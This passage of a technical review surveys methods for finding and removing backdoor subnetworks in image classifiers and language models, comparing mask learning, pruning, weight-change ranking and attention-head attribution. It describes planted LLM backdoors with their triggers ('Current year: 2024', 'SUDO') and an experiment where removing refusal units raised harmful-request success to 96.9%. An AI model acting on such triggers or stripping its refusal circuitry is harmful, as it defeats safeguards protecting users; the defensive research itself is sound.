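| Measure | With the estimator | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed | 0.42% | 0.10% |
| ASR | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Word overlap with reference answers on triggered prompts | 52.7% | 0.0% |
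| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.2% | 25.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.0% | 23.0% |

Without the estimator, the model collapsed. It scored 25.9% on MMLU, about what guessing would score on four-option questions. It no longer gave the planted refusal because it no longer gave useful answers of any kind. ASR alone doesn't reveal this, because the two versions look equally good by that measure, and the version without the estimator seems to have found a smaller removal set.

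The goal of a second experiment was to find the units that make Llama refuse harmful requests. Removing the units found with the estimator raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8% to 96.9%. Removing the units found without it raised the share to only 21.1%, and the GSM8k score was lower (41.9%, compared with 67.6%).

These results show that the estimator matters in SafeSeek, but they do not rule out fractional masks in general. If the runs without the estimator also started at z = 0.2, every neuron would have begun at 55% of its normal strength, which could badly damage a 32-layer model before the search had removed anything. A fairer comparison would start the fractional mask close to 1, as several methods for image classifiers do and work reasonably well.

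### Invertible Masking using Selection

Dunnett and colleagues learn their mask and inverse mask without knowing the trigger, and both masks are fractional. In this method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), each channel has two trainable numbers between 0 and 1. The first, a, determines which of the masks keeps the channel, and the second, s, determines whether both do. The formulas are

mask = σ(k[a − 0.5]) + s·σ(k[0.5 − a])

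inverse = σ(k[0.5 − a]) + s·σ(k[a − 0.5]),

where σ is the sigmoid and k = 20 makes it steep. The extreme cases show how they work:

| a | s | Mask | Inverse mask | Role of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Clean task only |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Backdoor only |
| Any | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shared by both |

The two entries always add up to 1 + s, so without s no channel could belong to the shared backbone.

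The training has three parts, all of which use clean images:

1. **Initialisation.** Adjust a and s so that the network with the mask agrees with the original on clean images and the network with the inverse mask disagrees. This keeps channels that matter only to the clean task out of the inverse network.
2. **Inner search.** For each image, look for a small change to the pixels that alters the original network's answer and leads the inverse-masked network to the same new answer. Since the inverse network lacks the main clean channels, the change has to work through the remaining ones, which should include the backdoor.
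3. **Outer update.** Adjust a and s so that the network with the mask gives the original, correct answer despite these changes. Repeat the inner search after each update.

The agreement loss is −log(q·r), where q and r are the two networks' lists of class probabilities and q·r is their dot product. The disagreement loss is −log(1 − q·r). If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.8 and 0.2, the dot product is 0.74, the agreement loss is 0.30 and the disagreement loss is 1.35. Neither loss can fall below zero, so the disagreement loss avoids the unlimited reward for differing from the original network that SafeSeek's circuit loss allows.

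The inner search often finds something like the real trigger. In most tests, the images it altered were classified as the attacker's target class more often than chance, and the repair worked better when this happened more often. Initialisation matters most for the harder attacks. In tests on traffic signs, skipping it raised the ASR after repair from 1.1% to 56.1% for an attack that uses a different trigger on each image, but made almost no difference for a sticker attack.

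### Which way the IMS penalty acts

Dunnett and colleagues add an L1 penalty on s, with λ rising from 0 to 10. They say this prevents excessive pruning. As printed, however, the penalty adds λ times the average of s, so minimising it would encourage pruning by pushing s towards 0, where one of the masks must remove the channel.

The appendices mostly support the text. According to one passage, a stronger gradient from the penalty discourages selection, meaning that fewer channels become eligible for removal. The authors also drop the penalty for vision transformers because these networks tolerate heavy pruning, which makes sense only if the penalty limits pruning. But according to a third passage, a larger λ could push more values of s below 0.5, which suggests the opposite.

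The experiments do not settle the question. A larger λ generally left more of the backdoor in place and did less harm to clean accuracy. A limit on pruning would have this effect, but the printed formula could too. If the formula forced every s to 0, the search might protect clean accuracy by assigning nearly all the channels to the mask, which would then remove almost nothing.

The intended penalty most likely applies to 1 − s. Someone reimplementing the method can check this by raising λ and counting the channels with s below 0.5. If the penalty limits pruning, the count should fall.

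Whether the method works can also depend on λ. For the attack with a different trigger on each image, raising λ from 10 to 15 increased the ASR from 1.1% to 52.1%. For the sticker attack, the ASR was still only 1.3% at λ = 50.

### How well IMS works

Dunnett and colleagues tested eight attacks on four network designs and three datasets, at three levels of poisoning. The table gives median results with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. FT-SAM and SAU are defences that retrain the weights, and the other four are based on pruning.

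| Method | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy lost (%) | Triggered images not restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5 / 6.0 / 12.4 | 3.2 / 6.2 / 0.4 | 66.5 / 56.1 / 36.7 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 51.4 / 25.2 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 58.5 / 56.9 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 71.1 / 80.6 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 90.2 / 93.3 / 89.6 |
| IMS | 5.6 / 4.7 / 4.2 | 17.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 | 38.9 / 28.5 / 21.2 |
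| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 4.8 / 3.3 | 19.0 / 3.6 / 0.0 | 55.3 / 33.7 / 15.5 |
| SAU | 1.9 / 2.0 / 2.3 | 23.5 / 11.6 / 4.5 | 57.7 / 42.1 / 37.1 |

The last two columns are relative to the original clean accuracy. A value of 28.5% in the last column means that accuracy on triggered images recovered to 71.5% of that level.

IMS had the lowest median ASR of the pruning methods at every data size. With 2 or 10 images per class, it also restored more triggered images than the retraining methods did, although FT-SAM restored more with 100. However, IMS lost more clean accuracy than the other pruning methods. With two images per class, its loss was 17.3%, about twice that of the next-worst pruning method tested, though Dunnett and colleagues call the extra loss marginal.

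The method failed in some settings. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the sticker attack still succeeded 90.1% of the time with 10 images per class and 63.0% with 100. In a small test on vision transformers, IMS reduced the success rates of two attacks to 7% or less, but the attack that uses a different trigger for each image still succeeded more than 67% of the time.

IMS also doesn't extract a compact backdoor network. In the tests, between 0.2% and 13% of channels had s below 0.5, so the inverse mask keeps at least 87% of them. IMS can suggest which channels distinguish the backdoor from the clean task, but producing a small subnetwork would need a further penalty on the shared channels.

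### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

The 2021 method of Wu and Wang learns a mask only to remove the backdoor, without a sparsity penalty. It relies on their finding that slightly changing a backdoored network's neurons can make it classify clean images as the attacker's target class. A neuron that is nearly inactive on clean images can become active if its weights and bias grow slightly.

Their method starts every mask entry at 1 and alternates between two steps. First, it changes each neuron's weights and bias by up to 40% in whichever direction increases the error on clean images. It then adjusts the mask to reduce a weighted sum of the error without these changes (20%) and with them (80%):

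minimise over m ∈ [0,1]ⁿ: 0.2 L(m⊙w, b) + 0.8 max L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b),

where w and b are the weights and biases, and δ and ξ are the changes, each between −0.4 and 0.4. A neuron with a mask entry of 1 can have its weights scaled up to 1.4 times their original size, but with an entry of 0 the limit is 0.4. Lowering the entry therefore limits how far the changes can activate a backdoor neuron, and this replaces the sparsity penalty as the reason to turn units down. After 2,000 steps, the method prunes neurons with entries below 0.2.

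Wu and Wang trained the mask while making changes to the neurons. With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. When they trained the mask without the changes to the neurons, no mask entry came close to zero and the ASR stayed high. If a network already classifies clean images correctly, removing a backdoor that those images don't activate does little to lower the loss.

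The later tests by Dunnett and colleagues were less favourable, with a median ASR of 16.7% even with 100 images per class, possibly because the size of the changes needs tuning for each architecture. Wu and Wang had to halve it for MobileNet-V2, a compact image network. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline, but with changes of only 1.2% and a pruning threshold of 0.5.

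A successor described in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) alters the images instead of the neurons and keeps fractional mask values. This may weaken a backdoor, but it saves no computation, because a channel scaled to 30% strength needs as much arithmetic as one at full strength.

### A procedure for extracting the circuit

This procedure combines the most useful parts of these methods for a researcher who has the trigger. A researcher who doesn't have it can use the altered images from the IMS inner search in place of triggered inputs, but the result will then depend on how closely the alterations resemble the real trigger.

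1. **Prepare the data.** Collect about 100 clean inputs and make a triggered copy of each, paired with the attacker's output. Set aside separate inputs for choosing the mask and for the final test.
2. **Attach the mask.** Freeze the network's weights and give each unit a trainable z of 0.2. Use the 0/1 mask in the forward pass and the straight-through estimator in the backward pass. A learning rate of 0.01 is a reasonable start, since both Yu and colleagues and *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of circuits in a vision transformer, use it.
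3. **Set a loss budget.** Decide how much worse than the full network the circuit may be on triggered inputs. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) fixes such a budget for one of its extraction methods and picks the smallest tested circuit that meets it. Choosing the budget in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.
4. **Estimate the largest useful λ.** Measure how much the loss on triggered inputs rises when every unit is off, and divide by the number of units you hope to keep. If the loss rises by 5 and the target is 5,000 units, λ must be below 0.001 per unit, or an empty mask will have a lower total. If your code averages the penalty, multiply this limit by the number of units.
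5. **Train first with λ = 0, then raise it.** Check that the masked network still carries out the attack before adding the penalty. Start at about a hundredth of the limit and double λ each time the loss levels off, continuing from the current mask. At each stage, save the mask and record its kept fraction, loss and ASR on the first set of held-out inputs.
6. **Stop when the loss exceeds the budget.** Go back to the smallest saved mask that met it. If the ASR collapsed in a single step, try values of λ between the last two. If every mask failed, start again with a smaller λ or finer units.
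7. **Test the final 0/1 mask.** Run the circuit alone on the inputs reserved for the final test, with and without the trigger. If you also learned a removal set, check the remaining network on ordinary tasks, because a collapsed model can have an ASR of zero.
8. **Repeat the search.** In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, two identical runs over 74,160 units disagreed on about 3% of them. For a circuit that contains only 1% or 2% of the network, a disagreement of that size could exceed the circuit itself. Units that appear in every run are the safest ones to interpret.

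## Pruning and ranking instead of learning a mask

Another way to extract a backdoor subnetwork is to score every unit and keep the highest-scoring ones. The score can be the size of a weight, how far a unit's weights move during unlearning, or how much the unit raises the probability of the attacker's output. These methods are easier to set up than a mask search, and some work without the trigger. Their main weakness is that they mostly score each unit separately.

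### Iterative magnitude pruning

A weight close to zero adds little to the neuron it feeds, so deleting the smallest weights should do the least damage. The lottery ticket procedure of Frankle and Carbin does this repeatedly:

1. Give the network random starting weights θ₀ and a mask of ones.
2. Train the masked network.
3. Set the mask to zero for the smallest p% of the remaining weights, by absolute value.
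4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀ and return to step 2.

The name comes from the hypothesis that a large network contains a few "winning tickets", small subnetworks that happen to start with weights that let them train well on their own.

Chen and colleagues ran this procedure on training data that might be poisoned, without clean samples or any knowledge of the trigger. After each pruning except the last, they reset the weights to the values they had after three passes over the data, instead of to θ₀. They kept the trained weights after the last pruning because resetting them would erase the backdoor. Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights, so the fraction left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ, which is 64% after two rounds, 11% after ten and 0.05% after 34.

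Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-20s, a small image classifier, on a version of CIFAR-10 in which 1% of the images had a coloured 5×5-pixel patch in the upper right corner. With more than 10% of its weights left, the network's clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to their original levels. Below 1%, the two diverged, and with 0.05% of the weights left, the ASR was 94.49% while clean accuracy was 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They call this subnetwork a "winning Trojan ticket", though a network that output the target class for every image would score similarly.

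The procedure requires much more training than the original network, which took 200 passes over the data. The 34 rounds would take about 6,800 passes if each used the full schedule. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that pruning slows down their pipeline, and they leave a faster version for larger networks to future work. Retraining also changes the weights, so the ticket belongs to a new network trained on the same data. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know which weights carry the backdoor in a network that someone else supplied.

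Pruning methods that take less compute, such as one-shot magnitude pruning and SNIP, also produced winning Trojan tickets. One-shot magnitude pruning removes all the unwanted weights in a single step, while SNIP scores each weight by how sensitive the loss is to it. Random pruning did not work, so the choice of weights matters as well as their number.

Iterative pruning worked when each round removed 10% or 20% of the remaining weights, but not 40%. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing 40% is too aggressive to preserve the backdoor. This explanation is less convincing because one-shot pruning succeeds while removing far more at once. Larger steps may instead skip the narrow range of sizes at which the subnetwork keeps the backdoor but can no longer perform the normal task.

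### The Trojan score

Without the trigger, a defender cannot measure ASR and so needs another way to choose the size of the subnetwork. Chen and colleagues train each pruned network for ten more steps on the same data, with the mask fixed, and measure how stable it is. If φ₁ is the pruned network and φ₂ is the same network after the extra training, the Trojan score is

S = max over α ∈ [0,1] of E(αφ₁ + (1−α)φ₂) − [E(φ₁) + E(φ₂)] / 2,

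where E is the error on the training data. The expression αφ₁ + (1−α)φ₂ mixes the two sets of weights, so the first term is the highest error on a straight line between the two networks. The second term is the average error at the two ends. If the extra training barely changes the network, the score is close to zero. Chen and colleagues calculate it at every size and select the subnetwork with the highest score. In their plots, this was also where the ASR stayed high after clean accuracy had collapsed.

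However, the score can be high for other reasons. Suppose the error is 88% before the extra training and 60% after it, and falls steadily along the line between the two networks. The score is then 0.88 − 0.74 = 0.14, even though the error never peaks between them. The maximum includes both ends of the line, so the score is always at least half the difference between their errors. Anything that lets a heavily pruned network improve quickly will therefore raise the score, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

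The method wrongly indicated a Trojan ticket in two of ten runs on clean training data. It failed to locate the ticket in three of ten runs with a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which pruned networks to inspect than for deciding whether a backdoor exists.

The ten extra steps also lowered the ASR. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is mostly encoded in the pattern of surviving connections. But the extra steps changed only the values of the weights, so the drop suggests that the values matter too.

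### Recovering the trigger from a pruned network

The main use of the winning Trojan ticket is trigger inversion, the search for an input pattern that reproduces the backdoor's effect. For each class, an optimiser searches for a small patch that makes the network classify 100 random-noise images as that class. The class that needs the smallest patch is the suspected target. The ticket has lost most of the features used for normal classification, so there are fewer patterns other than the planted trigger for the search to find.

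This table gives the ASR of the recovered triggers:

| Network and dataset | Planted trigger | Search on the full network | Search on the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | Grey patch | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch | 48.0% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | Clean-label attack | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch | 33.6% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18, nine-class ImageNet | Coloured patch | 9.8% (wrong class) | 98.7% |
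| ResNet-20s, YouTube Face (1,283 classes) | Coloured patch | 6.2% (wrong class) | 67.0% |

Replacing the noise with 100 clean images improved the full network's result for the coloured patch on CIFAR-10 from 48.0% to 72.6%, still well below the ticket's 99.8%.

These gains depend on finding a subnetwork of the right size. For the same coloured patch, Chen and colleagues also searched for the trigger in a subnetwork that had kept both its clean accuracy and its ASR. The search identified the wrong class, and the recovered trigger worked only 8.6% of the time, much less often than the trigger recovered from the full network. Searching a subnetwork that had lost both its clean accuracy and its ASR also identified the wrong class.

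The method also has trouble with some less visible triggers. WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, normally adds random noise during training to make the trigger harder to recover. With this noise, searching for the trigger failed on both the ticket and the full network. Without it, the trigger recovered from the ticket had an ASR of 96.7%, compared with 40.1% for the one recovered from the full network.

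### Ranking units by weight change

A defender with a finished network and some clean samples can avoid retraining altogether. In Sanitizer, the method that Luo and Chow designed for jointly trained models, a server receives the clients' models but not their data or triggers. It has its own clean samples, equal to 5% of the dataset, and uses them to unlearn the normal task. It then gives each unit a score called the unit weight change. This is the sum of absolute weight changes that Lin and colleagues used for neurons, extended to other units:

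- **Neuron in a fully connected layer:** add up the changes in the weights that connect it to the adjacent layer.
- **Channel in a convolutional layer:** add up the changes over all input channels and every position in the filter.
- **Attention head:** add up the changes in the head's own weights.

The server ranks the units within each layer and keeps the top N% (20% by default). For example, suppose a layer has four channels with three weights each:

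| Channel | Weights before | Weights after | Unit weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| B | 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.6, 0.7, −0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| C | −0.6, 0.2, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| D | 0.2, −0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, −0.8, 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7 |

The order is B, D, C, A. With N = 50, the subnetwork keeps B and D. Magnitude pruning could easily make a different choice. The original weights of C have absolute values that add up to 1.3, the most of any channel, but they hardly change when the network unlearns its normal task.

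Selecting within each layer leaves some units in every layer, which a subnetwork needs to run alone. It also avoids comparing units of very different sizes. In a typical ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a channel in the first layer has 27 weights and one in the last layer has 4,608, so a single ranking of raw sums would favour the later layers. But selecting within each layer also makes every layer keep the same share of its units, even if the backdoor needs many in one layer and hardly any in another.

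On CIFAR-10, the extracted ResNet-18 subnetworks, run alone, averaged 99.98% success on triggered inputs and 14.60% clean accuracy. Luo and Chow did not report these two figures for other subnetwork sizes. They did test the whole Sanitizer procedure with N = 10, after which 98.77% of tests with the clients' legitimate triggers still gave the intended output. This suggests that the smaller subnetworks were good enough for finding triggers, but it does not measure how well they carried out the attack.

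Sanitizer reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of the malicious triggers from 97.0% to 12.2%. The server zeroed the top-ranked 20% of units in each client's full model throughout training, then retrained the final model. The retraining also teaches the model to ignore the recovered triggers on natural images, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the ranking alone. In a vision transformer, where the method selects attention heads as well as other units, the final ASR was 11.3%.

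But the scores do not show whether two units do the same job. If a backdoor has two redundant paths and unlearning changes both, the ranking keeps both. This is useful for deleting the backdoor, but it makes a sufficient subnetwork larger than necessary.

### Testing attention heads one at a time

In language models, researchers can measure directly how much each attention head contributes to the attacker's output. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, did this for Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open-weight chat models. Miao Yu is the first author of both this paper and SafeSeek. For each model, they planted three backdoors by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned:

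- **Refusal:** the model gives a fixed refusal when the prompt begins "Current year: 2024".
- **Jailbreak:** the model answers harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO".
- **News label:** the model labels sports stories as world news when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the article.

The ranking starts with the average output of every head at the last token of the prompt, taken over triggered prompts. The researchers then run a clean prompt, replace one head's output with its triggered average and measure how much more likely the attacker's output has become. They call the increase the causal indirect effect:

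CIE = P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n),

where x is the clean prompt, y′ is the attacker's output and n is its length in tokens. The exponent 1/n turns the probability of the whole output into an average per token, so that long outputs do not all score close to zero. For example, suppose replacing a head raises the probability of a two-token output from 0.0001 to 0.04. The averages per token are 0.01 and 0.2, so the effect is 0.19. Averaging over many prompts gives the head's final score.

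This needs no training, but it may still take a lot of compute. Because the attacker's output is known in advance, one forward pass gives the probability of all its tokens, whereas measuring ASR would require generating them one by one. Even so, testing 1,024 heads on the 1,000 clean prompts used in the published set-up would take about a million forward passes. SafeSeek's search runs two masked networks on two versions of 100 prompts, 100 times over, for a total of about 40,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. The gap would be much wider for neurons, because Llama-3.1-8B has 448 times as many feed-forward neurons as heads and this method has to test each one separately.

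To check the ranking, Yu and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring heads together and measured the ASR on 256 triggered prompts:

| Model and backdoor | No heads deleted | 4 heads | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, news label | 100.0% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.8% | 39.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
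| Qwen2.5, news label | 91.9% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100.0% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9% | 73.4% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The abstract reports that deleting about 3% of heads cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), the version listed for ICML 2026, repeats the claim. It holds for only two of the six cases, the news-label and jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5, deleting 32 heads left a higher ASR than deleting 16, so deleting more heads from the ranking can make the removal less effective.

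An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives better evidence that the top heads carry a signal from the trigger. They added up the top 32 heads' average outputs on triggered prompts and inserted the total into the model's internal state on clean prompts. At the best layer, this raised the ASR from zero to between 27% and 100%, depending on the model and backdoor. Totals from randomly chosen heads never raised it above 7%. The top heads can therefore help set off the attack even when deleting them does not stop it.

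An independent reproduction, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found that some of the reported drop in ASR came from changes in wording. With 32 heads deleted from Llama-2, the refusal backdoor had an ASR of 65% on new prompts, close to the original result. But this measure counts only the exact planted sentence, and many of the other answers were refusals that began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Counting every refusal raised the figure to about 99%. In both models, deleting heads also worsened answers to ordinary prompts.

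### What single-unit tests miss

Testing one head at a time can give misleading scores when heads work together. Suppose two heads respond to the trigger. The result depends on whether the backdoor needs both of them and on which test the researcher uses:

| How the backdoor works | Add one head's signal to a clean prompt | Delete one head on a triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | The attack fires | The attack still fires |
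| Both heads are needed | Nothing happens | The attack stops |

The first test finds heads that are enough on their own but misses heads that only work in combination, and the second test does the opposite. *Backdoor Attribution* ranks heads with the first test and checks them with the second, deletion, which may explain some of its weak results. In Llama-2, replacing one head in layer 30 raised the probability of the planted refusal by about 20 percentage points per token, yet deleting the top four heads together left the ASR at 100%, as we would expect if other parts of the model can take over for the deleted heads.

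The parts most important for the backdoor may not be attention heads. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identified the feed-forward modules as the most important, and a ranking limited to heads cannot find them.

A head may also score highly because it helps produce the kind of output the attacker wants. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied backdoors that make a model switch languages, in models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The heads that process the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language, with a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) between 0.18 and 0.43. At those values, two sets of 30 heads would share 9 to 18. Deleting the shared heads could damage the model's normal use of language.

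*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a similar problem with a faster ranking method, which multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient to approximate the effect of deleting each feature without testing them separately. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps the model write French, even if changing it does not control the backdoor that switches the model to French. Researchers therefore need to test the ranked features by deleting or changing them.

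A learned mask avoids part of this problem by testing units in combination from the start. When Yu and colleagues limited SafeSeek's mask to attention heads, deleting 3.61% of them cut the ASR of a refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B from 100% to 6.6%. The model's score on GSM8k, the school mathematics test, was 72.5% before the deletion and 72.9% after. Ranking heads in Llama-2 and deleting a similar share had left a refusal backdoor with an ASR of 69.5%. The comparison favours the learned mask, but it is not controlled, because the models and triggers were different.

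### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Computing cost | Units | How it judges them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative magnitude pruning | The possibly poisoned training set | Dozens of training runs | Weights | Separately, with retraining between rounds |
| Weight change after unlearning | Clean samples | A short unlearning run | Neurons, channels or heads | Separately, within each layer |
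| Replacing one head at a time | Clean and triggered prompts, and the attacker's output | No training, but up to about a million forward passes | Attention heads | Separately |
| Learned mask (SafeSeek) | About 100 prompts, the trigger and the attacker's output | About 30 minutes on an A100 for an eight-billion-parameter model | Weights, neurons, heads or layers | Together |

Learning a mask is usually the better choice for a researcher who has the trigger. Replacing heads one at a time is still useful for studying how the trigger's signal moves through a model, because it measures each head separately. For a researcher with only clean samples, weight-change ranking is the starting point that needs the least compute. Magnitude pruning is mainly worth trying when the network is small and the suspect training set is the only data available. One-shot pruning is the better version to try first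 because it avoids the repeated retraining.

A researcher can also combine a ranking with a learned mask. To find a removal set in a large model, they can shortlist the highest-scoring units, learn a mask over those and leave every other unit switched on, which makes the search much smaller. A shortlist is riskier for finding a sufficient subnetwork, because the general-purpose units that the subnetwork needs may score poorly on any test designed to find the backdoor.

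## How attack success falls as the subnetwork shrinks

A mask search or a ranking can produce subnetworks of many sizes. A researcher measures the attack success rate (ASR) at each size to find the smallest subnetwork in which the attack still works.

### Running the sweep

1. Choose the sizes. With a ranking, set the kept fraction directly. With a learned mask, vary λ and record the kept fraction that each value produces. Halving the size each time works better than equal steps, because ASR may not change until the subnetwork is very small.
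2. Run each subnetwork alone on held-out inputs. Record the ASR, the clean accuracy and the share of clean inputs that receive the attacker's output. For the last figure, leave out images that belong to the target class.
3. Repeat the whole sweep with several random seeds and plot the range as well as the average.
4. Calculate retention, which is the subnetwork's ASR divided by the full network's. Pick the smallest subnetwork above a threshold chosen before the sweep, such as 95%.

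For example, suppose a sweep on a ten-class image classifier gives these results:

| Kept fraction | ASR | Clean accuracy | Clean images given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 93% | 1% |
| 20% | 98% | 71% | 4% |
| 5% | 97% | 34% | 9% |
| 2% | 95% | 18% | 15% |
| 1% | 96% | 10% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 10% | 11% |

A retention of 95% requires an ASR of at least 93.1%. The 1% subnetwork meets this threshold, but it gives the target label to almost every image and so no longer detects the trigger, which makes the 2% subnetwork the right choice. Setting a limit for the last column in advance also helps. Without a value for that column, it is unclear whether the "winning Trojan ticket" of Chen and colleagues resembles the 2% subnetwork or the 1% one.

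Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, track a related quantity called prediction entropy:

PE = −Σᵢ fᵢ log fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of test images that the network assigns to class i. With ten classes, PE is 2.30 if the network uses them all equally and zero if it gives every image the same label. A sudden drop on clean images is a sign that the subnetwork has collapsed onto one class, even if nobody knows which class the attacker chose.

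Small differences in ASR may be due to chance. With 256 triggered prompts, an ASR of 95% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a subnetwork at 94% and another at 96% are hard to tell apart. A curve for random subnetworks of the same sizes is also worth plotting. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of circuits in language models, compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones of equal size, and every circuit beat all 100.

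### Why the threshold matters

The size of the chosen subnetwork can depend heavily on the performance threshold. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, searched GPT-2 Small, an early language model, for the circuit that identifies which of two named people a sentence refers to. Recovering 85% of the model's performance took 1,000 connections between components, 90% took 4,000, and 95% took 16,000, about half of the model's 32,491 connections.

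The threshold also changed which of two models had the smaller circuit. Elimadi trained a second version of GPT-2 Small to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. At the 70% threshold, this version needed 1,000 connections and the ordinary one needed 512. At 95%, it needed 2,000, an eighth as many as the ordinary one. A researcher who picked the threshold after seeing the curves could support either conclusion, so fixing one threshold in advance and reporting the sizes at several others is safer.

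These minimum sizes also depend on which sizes Elimadi tested. If a circuit with 2,000 connections fails and one with 4,000 passes, the true minimum for that ranking could be anywhere between them. A backdoor sweep has the same problem, and the remedy is to test more sizes near the threshold.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, avoids choosing a threshold by calculating the area under the whole curve. This is useful for comparing search methods, but it can hide the size that matters in practice. In Elimadi's experiment, the ordinary model had the larger area (0.87 versus 0.60) even though it needed eight times as many connections at the 95% threshold.

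### The flat part and the cliff

ASR often stays almost level as the subnetwork shrinks, then drops sharply. One reason is that ASR measures only whether the attack succeeds on each image, not the margin. Suppose the target class leads its nearest rival by 9 to 11 points on every triggered image, and each removal cuts the lead by 0.5. ASR stays at 100% for the first 17 removals and reaches zero by the 22nd. The leads are similar because every image contains the same trigger. On clean images, the correct class might lead by 1 to 19 points, so clean accuracy would fall much more gradually.

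Long outputs can make the drop steeper. If a language model samples each token of a 20-token refusal correctly with probability 0.99, the whole refusal appears 82% of the time. At 0.90 per token, it appears 12% of the time. Plotting the loss on triggered inputs alongside ASR can therefore reveal earlier that the attack is weakening.

Attack success can also fall because pruning breaks the path from input to output. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) describes "layer-collapse", in which a pruning method removes every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights that could be removed. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) points out that removing the same fraction from every layer pushes the smallest layer towards collapse first. The first layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 1,728 weights, so keeping 0.05% of each layer would leave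 it with less than one weight. Keeping a minimum number of units in each layer prevents this.

The size at which performance collapses depends on the network and on whether single weights or whole structures are pruned. Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026), in *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, measured ordinary accuracy while pruning two image classifiers. The accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, collapsed when about 2% of its single weights remained, or at about 10% when they removed whole structures such as channels. A vision transformer's accuracy collapsed with about 40% left. In both networks, most of the damage was in a few layers or types of component.

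They locate the start of the cliff with the second difference of accuracy,

A(sᵢ₊₁) − 2A(sᵢ) + A(sᵢ₋₁),

where sᵢ is the share removed at step i. The cliff begins at the first step where this falls below −0.5. If three evenly spaced sizes have ASRs of 97%, 96% and 60%, the second difference is 60 − 192 + 97 = −35. For ASR measured on a few hundred prompts, −0.5 is too sensitive, because chance alone can move the result by several points.

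Networks tend to tolerate more pruning when their task is easier. Pesce and colleagues pruned a four-layer network in 5,000 steps, retraining it after each one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its performance collapsed with less than 1% of its connections left. On KMNIST, a harder set of Japanese characters, accuracy began to fall earlier and the collapse came at about 1.2%. Recognising a fixed trigger is usually easier than the network's normal task, which would explain why ASR can stay high after clean accuracy has fallen. Pesce and colleagues also found that performance fell much faster without retraining. A mask search leaves the weights unchanged, so the sharp drop may come at a larger size than in a network retrained during pruning.

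In language models, the effect also depends on which layers are removed. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) found that a model's preference for the right answer appears abruptly at a certain depth. Removing layers after that point usually left the choice intact, but removing earlier ones caused performance to collapse. Models in which this preference appeared later could lose fewer layers (correlation −0.96).

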